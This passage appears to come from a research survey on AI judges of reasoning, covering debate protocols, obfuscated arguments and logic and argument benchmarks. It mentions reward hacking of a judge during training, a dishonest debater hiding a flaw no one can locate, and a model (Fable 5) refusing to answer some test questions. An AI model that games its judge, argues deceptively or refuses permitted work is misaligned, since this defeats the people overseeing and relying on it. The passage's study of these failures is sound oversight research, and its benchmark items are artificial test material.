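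Two other precautions failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking than scoring them one at a time, even though comparing pairs had worked better for choosing among finished proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. Requiring numbered steps also made things worse.

All of this work concerned mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that when no fact settles the question, a judge may have much more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones.

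### Debates judged by people

Kenton and colleagues' method is a form of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In the usual version, two copies of a model defend opposing answers and a person or weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that honest answers will win because refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In early work described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters by having them argue against themselves made judges more accurate.

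In other early work, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it did not reliably beat a judge answering alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Neither side had hidden evidence. Readers picked an answer, read the debate, and picked again. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

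Accuracy on related questions the debate had not covered rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to these questions, but the data provide no real evidence of that.

Models gained less than people from reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models were much more accurate than the people to begin with, so they had less room to improve. In panels of copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it, so adding copies of the same judge is a poor defence against a persuasive falsehood.

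### Flaws that nobody can locate

In principle, an opponent can greatly reduce a judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single wrong step. The judge checks only that step and its two inputs. For a computation of $m$ steps, the judge has to read at most about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits of the debate, or 23 bits for a million steps.

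This works only if the opponent can find the wrong step. In 2020, Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater can choose an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with numbers that are hard to factor.

For example, someone who wants to pass off 8,633 (89 × 97) as prime could split the possible divisors into ranges and claim that no number from 2 to 9 divides it, none from 10 to 19, and so on up to 92. Every claim is true except the one about 80 to 89. An opponent can find the false claim by trying each divisor, because the number is small. For a suitable 600-digit number, a quick test still shows that it isn't prime, but there is no practical way to find a divisor, so the opponent knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which. Saying only that there is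 a mistake somewhere gives the judge nothing to check, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

Later protocols try to get around this. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), one from 2024 handles only a limited class of problems, and the prover-estimator debate of 2025 extends it. In the 2025 version, the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to name the false one. If one of 1,000 claims is false and neither side can tell which, the opponent can give each a probability of 99.9%. Together, these estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to reject an argument that needs all of them. The guarantee requires stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

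Philosophy has arguments of this kind too. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Almost everyone rejects the conclusion, but nobody can say which grain's removal stops the sand from being a heap. As in any long chain of reasoning, tiny doubts about each of the 9,999 removals can add up to make the conclusion improbable.

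A critic can make a good objection to a long argument without naming a false step, by explaining how small doubts about its many plausible steps add up. But LMCA gives no credit for vague complaints, and a judge trained on its ratings might mistake this objection for one. Developers could test for this by including long arguments with many plausible steps in the training set, along with both vague complaints and objections of this kind.

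## Testing whether a model can reason and judge reasoning

A model can earn a high reward in training without learning to follow an argument, so developers need separate tests of what it learned. A useful set of tests covers both reasoning and judging reasoning, checks the reasoning as well as the answer, and uses material that differs from the training data in known ways.

### Writing and checking need separate scores

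Most reasoning benchmarks consist of problems for a model to solve, which tests whether it can construct arguments. To test whether it can assess them, a developer has to give it arguments that someone else wrote, including plausible bad ones, and ask it to identify any flaws.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that tests whether models can reason and judge reasoning in formal logic. Its 15 tasks include writing proofs, checking them, restoring hidden parts and filling gaps. Models write their answers in a formal language, so a program can mark every one, and the language is small enough to explain in a short prompt.

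In these results, the same model could be better at judging reasoning than at producing it. Models often wrote a proof containing a faulty inference, then rejected the same inference when they saw it alone. A developer who tested only how well the models checked inferences would have overestimated how well they wrote proofs.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a number. A model first uses a concept, and a second prompt then tests whether it applies the concept in the same way. For example, it might write an argument to illustrate hasty generalisation and later have to say whether that argument is one. If $Z_i$ is 1 when the two uses agree on test $i$ and 0 when they don't, the consistency rate over $n$ tests is

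$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i$$

A low rate of agreement between the examples a model writes and its judgments of them reveals a problem, but a high rate is harder to interpret. A model that classifies every appeal to authority as a fallacy could write and judge examples with perfect agreement and still be wrong about all the reasonable appeals.

### Marking the reasoning

Scores for final answers can also make very different models look alike. These are the results of three models from 2025 on MATH 500, which marks only answers, and on one of ProofGrid's easier proof-writing tasks:

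| Model | MATH 500 | Proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score half a point apart when graded on answers and 45 points apart when graded on proofs. Grading the reasoning may not fully explain why the second gap is larger, because one test covers competition mathematics and the other covers abstract logic.

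A strict checker can fail a good proof over a misplaced symbol. ProofGrid's checker therefore tolerates small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. This more lenient marking revealed that some models planned proofs surprisingly well but made mistakes carrying out the steps. ProcessBench's expert labels for the first error serve the same purpose for mathematical prose.

Informal arguments have no such checker, but LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques, can still be used to test how well a model constructs arguments. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques of that position. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate. If the first model was trained against a similar judge, its critiques would also need human ratings, because it may have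 learned to exploit weaknesses that both judges share.

### What to hold out

Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets usually makes the test too easy. If ten critiques of utilitarianism are divided between the two sets, a judge can learn from the training set that a certain objection gets high ratings and recognise it in the test set. Keeping all critiques of a position in the same set prevents this, and splitting by topic is stricter still.

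For formal logic, a developer can also hold out rules of inference and proof depths. A model might train on proofs of up to five steps and be tested on eight-step proofs, or train without contraposition and be tested on problems where contraposition gives the shortest proof. The held-out rule should be derivable from the rules the model has practised. The test set should also vary validity and believability independently, so that the content effect shows up as a difference in accuracy.

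The AA-Symmetry benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, uses 120 questions to measure how consistent a model's probabilities are when a question is presented differently. It reorders the options, swaps their labels, or negates a yes/no question. A model that gives a 70% probability to "yes" when asked whether a conclusion follows should give 30% to "yes" when asked whether the conclusion fails to follow. If it gives 70% again, it is probably responding to something other than the argument, such as a preference for saying yes.

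Developers should keep some test items private, because published items can end up in the training data of later models. Private datasets now make up 45% of Artificial Analysis's index of decision-making tests, up from 25% in the first version.

### How 90% accuracy can hide a bad judge

Suppose a test set has 900 good arguments and 100 bad ones, and two judges each get 90% of the verdicts right:

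| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments accepted | 882 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Bad arguments rejected | 18 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Judge A accepts 82% of the bad arguments. A program that approved everything without reading it would also score 90%.

The difference matters as soon as the share of good arguments changes. If a developer uses these judges to filter 1,000 arguments from a weak writer, only 30% of which are good, Judge A accepts 294 good arguments and 574 bad ones, so about two thirds of what it approves is bad. Judge B accepts 270 good arguments and 70 bad ones, so about a fifth of what it approves is bad.

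A test report should therefore give the share of bad arguments accepted and the share of good ones rejected, along with the number of each in the test. It should also say what a model would score without reading the arguments. A common correction for guessing is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

An accuracy of 70% becomes 40% on a balanced true/false test and 60% on a test with four equally likely options.

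Agreement between people gives a rough upper limit for a model's score. In TASTE, the test of choosing between research proposals, human experts agreed an estimated 77% of the time, so a model that matched 75% of the labels would be doing about as well as a person, though the same score would be poor on a test of formal validity.

Finally, a judge should be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis now includes this in its main score. Right answers earn between 50 and 100 points and wrong ones between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence, so a wrong answer scores lower when the model is more confident in it. In one of ProofGrid's gap-filling tasks, many models were badly overconfident, so keeping only their confident answers would not have reliably removed mistakes.

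### The main deductive benchmarks

Four benchmarks appear again and again in research on logical reasoning. FOLIO, first released in 2022, gives a short set of premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. An item might look like this:

> Everyone in the choir can read music.
> Nobody who can read music failed the audition.
> Tom is in the choir or the band.
> Conclusion: Tom did not fail the audition.

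The answer is "unknown" because Tom may be in the band. People wrote FOLIO's roughly 1,400 conclusions and the translations into first-order logic, and a program checked the labels against those translations.

ReClor (2020) has 6,138 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT and GMAT, the American admission tests for law and business schools. A typical question describes a café whose sales rose after it repainted its walls and concludes that the paint was responsible. The test-taker must pick the fact that would most weaken the argument, which might be that a rival next door closed in the same month. LogiQA (2020) has 8,678 broadly similar questions from China's civil service exam. Both datasets use the exam setters' answers as labels. Many of the questions concern an argument's strength rather than its validity, so a high score does not measure deduction alone.

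ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 generated grid puzzles, in which clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the doctor" determine who lives in which house. A program can guarantee that exactly one arrangement fits the clues.

Labels written by people are sometimes wrong. When Olausson and colleagues prepared FOLIO for a 2023 study of language models with theorem provers, they found problems in 22 of the 204 items in its validation set and removed them. If a tenth of a test is faulty, a two-point difference between strong models means very little. LogiQA's English translation also had problems and was redone in a 2023 revision.

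Leakage is harder to measure. Exam questions circulate online with answers and explanations, and the benchmarks have been public for years, so a recent model may have seen many of the items during pretraining. Models can also answer some questions from the options alone, without the passage or the question. ReClor found 440 such questions among its 1,000 test questions and reports results on them separately.

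Current models have little room left to improve on the easier tests. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard covers eight models, three of which score 95% or more, led by Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B at 97.3%. On ReClor, graduate students averaged 63% in the original study. The Qwen model trained on argument reconstructions reached 85%, though at 8 billion parameters it is far smaller than the leading models.

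A benchmark can still be useful when the best models approach full marks. ProofGrid distinguishes this from when most models score above 90%, and the test can no longer tell strong models from mediocre ones. ProofGrid includes tasks at several levels of difficulty, and in April 2026 no model could solve the hardest.

Generated benchmarks also let developers raise the difficulty as models improve. *LogiConBench* (2026) tests whether a model's statements contradict one another under logical rules. It reports that leading models already score above 95% on earlier tests of this kind, and introduces a generator that can produce unlimited combinations of rules, with labels and reasoning paths of a chosen depth. However, depth alone can overstate how much reasoning a problem requires. The audit of FLD×2 found shortcuts through supposedly long proofs.

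### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is the broadest current measure for contested questions. It is a weighted average of three tests: LMCA (60%), ACCoRD (20%) and DTBench (20%). Random guessing scores 0.

DTBench concerns decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Its questions involve agents whose choices are evidence about what similar agents, or accurate predictors, do. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both.

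Epoch AI explains that 130 of DTBench's 537 questions test which side a model takes, and these don't count towards the score. The other 407 have objectively correct answers, which don't depend on the side a model takes. For example, a question might ask what evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction, recommends in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right 60% of the time. The theory recommends taking one box, because that has an expected value of $600,000, while taking both has an expected value of $401,000.

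ACCoRD tests consistency. Separate copies of a model answer related questions, and a program checks whether the answers fit together. Suppose A is "some current AI systems are conscious" and B is "it is wrong to delete a conscious AI system". One copy gives a probability for A and another gives a probability for both A and B. Every situation in which both are true is one in which A is true, so the answers should satisfy

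$$P(A) \geq P(A \wedge B)$$

If the model answers 20% for A and 30% for the conjunction, we can tell that at least one answer must be wrong without settling whether AI systems are conscious. Using separate copies prevents the model from adjusting its second answer to match the first.

ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 of these constraints, in 18 types, and all require answers that are probabilities or preferences between options. Models wrote them, and the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

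This kind of consistency is necessary but not sufficient for correct answers. Answers that break the rules of probability cannot all be right, but many wrong sets of answers obey the rules. A model that gives a flat Earth a probability of 100% can be perfectly consistent if its other answers fit that claim. So can a model that takes a random side in every philosophical dispute, as long as it gives the same answers each time. The model trained on moral dilemmas likewise became more consistent without its judgments improving. Some constraints are also easy to satisfy without reasoning. A model that answers 50% to every question never breaks the rule about conjunctions, though it would fail a test in which the probabilities of three mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 100%.

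When B is almost certain given A, a violation of one point is much weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a violation of thirty. The two correct probabilities are then nearly equal, so ordinary variation between copies will put them in the wrong order about half the time.

### Where models stand on the index

In August 2026 the highest score was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 points either way. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the ceiling is about 91. Noise in the human ratings limits LMCA to about 85, while perfect scores are possible in principle on the other two tests, and

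$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

The remaining gap is in LMCA and ACCoRD, not decision theory. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, which is about 97 on a scale corrected for guessing (chance is 40%). If Opus 5 did about as well, its weighted average on LMCA and ACCoRD would be about 68, compared with a ceiling of about 89.

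Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to approach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027, but they are very unsure about ACCoRD. The index may need new tests by then to remain informative.

The best model on general benchmarks is not always the best on this index. Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many outside tests but scored below Opus 5 here, even though the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to reply. The index depends heavily on one group's judgment, since LMCA makes up 60% of it and one person rated nearly all of LMCA. It measures how well models judge arguments and keep their answers consistent, but not yet how well they write arguments.

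### Approving unsound research

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the more practical skill of judging whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. A bad proposal might compare a new method with a weak alternative or let test data leak into training.

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. ICLR reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall quality. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely, and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. The final set has 641 proposals with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

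Twelve models judged every proposal, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a strict one that told them to answer "low" unless the proposal was clearly strong:

| Model | Low-rated approved, ordinary prompt | High-rated approved, ordinary prompt | Low-rated approved, strict prompt | High-rated approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
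| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the low-rated proposals. Llama's overall accuracy was about 59%, almost exactly what it would have scored by approving every proposal.

The strict prompt mostly made models less willing to approve anything. The average of their accuracy on high-rated proposals and their accuracy on low-rated ones was about 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, where chance is 50%. GPT-5.4, the best model with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal when told to be strict. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its average rose from about 63% to 69%. Developers should therefore try several levels of strictness before concluding that one judge is better than another.

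The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read the full papers, and a disappointing result might have lowered their opinion of a reasonable plan. To check this, twelve researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher read each proposal, so these labels don't show how often two experts would agree. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest.

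### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

Feedback from programs costs much less than feedback from experts, so developers want training on mathematics and logic to improve judgment in all domains. The evidence that it does is mixed and mostly indirect.

In their 2025 paper on LMCA, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in which one model had a "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length before answering. Developers train this ability largely on mathematics and programming. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. No change was larger than 0.015, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.02.

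The researchers' best guess is that reasoning learned on checkable problems doesn't generalise to conceptual ones. Another possible explanation is that the models without thinking also wrote out an analysis before giving their ratings, so thinking may have added more text of the same quality. Claude Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs on Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and still missed the point. Examples in the prompt led models to reason more carefully and avoid some mistakes of this kind, so the problem was at least partly that they weren't using abilities they had.

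Later results look better for written reasoning. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked LMCA's critiques more accurately when it reasoned first than when it had to answer with a single digit. But this compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas the 2025 experiment compared a long analysis with a shorter one. The newer result shows that a strong 2026 model benefits from working through a critique, but not whether it learned to do so from mathematics.

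In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on transfer. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, separately varying the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward, which was either an answer check or a reward model trained on human preferences. They then tested each copy on mathematics and on open-ended conversation, where another model compared its replies with a reference model's.

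| Training prompts | Reward | MATH 500 | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| mathematics | answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| many subjects | answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| conversation | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

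Every kind of training improved performance in mathematics by a similar amount, including training on conversation with no answer key. Performance in conversation improved most with a reward model and open-ended prompts. Training with an answer check also improved it, but by much less. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better on conversation than the copies trained on 5,000.

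These were base models, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to give a proper answer. That would help explain why the choice of reward made so little difference to mathematics. But the share of MATH 500 answers with reasoning errors also fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so the gains there went beyond formatting.

The experiment is at best suggestive for contested arguments. The conversation tests measure which reply a judge model prefers, and a reply can win through helpfulness or style. Length and formatting don't explain the gap, since it remained on Arena-Hard after a correction for both. But none of the tests required a model to find the flaw in a bad argument. Training with a reward model based on preferences may also produce the confident, agreeable manner that makes a judge unreliable.

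A direct test would train one copy of a model on checkable logic and another on expert-rated critiques, using the same computing budget, and compare them on critiques of unfamiliar positions. Until there are such results, developers shouldn't assume that a model that excels at mathematics can judge a philosophical objection or a research plan, since leading models score near chance on TASTE.

### When the format lowers the score

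A misunderstanding about what kind of answer the test requires can also cause a low score. In July 2026, Kierans and colleagues investigated whether this explained the low scores on their test of reconstructing moral arguments.

One possible cause was that models were declining to argue for moral theories they had learned to avoid. The researchers read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found no sign of this. Instead, the model often listed several conclusions when the answer key had one, which lowers its score even if it includes the right one. If a model lists four conclusions and one is right, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.4.

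Kierans and colleagues then varied the instructions for five newer models. Telling them how many premises to find raised F1 on those questions from 0.488 to 0.665 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.519 to 0.679 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Asking for only the single most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but cut Gemini's to 0.200. A short explanation of what counts as a conclusion raised most models' scores, by as much as 0.11 in one set-up.

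Some of these instructions do more than remove a misunderstanding. Telling a model that an argument has exactly three premises gives it a hint that a reader of the original text wouldn't have. So although the higher scores show that the first results were a poor measure of reasoning, they don't show what the models could do unaided.

Format also affected the ranking. When the researchers picked the best instructions for each model after seeing the results, all five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68. This exaggerates their similarity, because choosing the best of many results also picks up lucky ones. With one fixed set of instructions for all models, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58 and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09. That lead is uncertain because a model marked the answers, and its agreement with a human marker was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). The researchers had also chosen the marking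 model by testing it on answers from just two other models. They had no human scores for comparison.

Removing the source text was the most revealing change. Given only the premises, and sometimes the name of the theory, models recovered the conclusions about as well as before, and some did much better. Gemini's F1 rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The arguments are standard, and the models had already learned them in pretraining, so the passage mainly led them to list extra claims. A developer can run the same check on almost any benchmark by removing the part a model should need and seeing whether the score falls.
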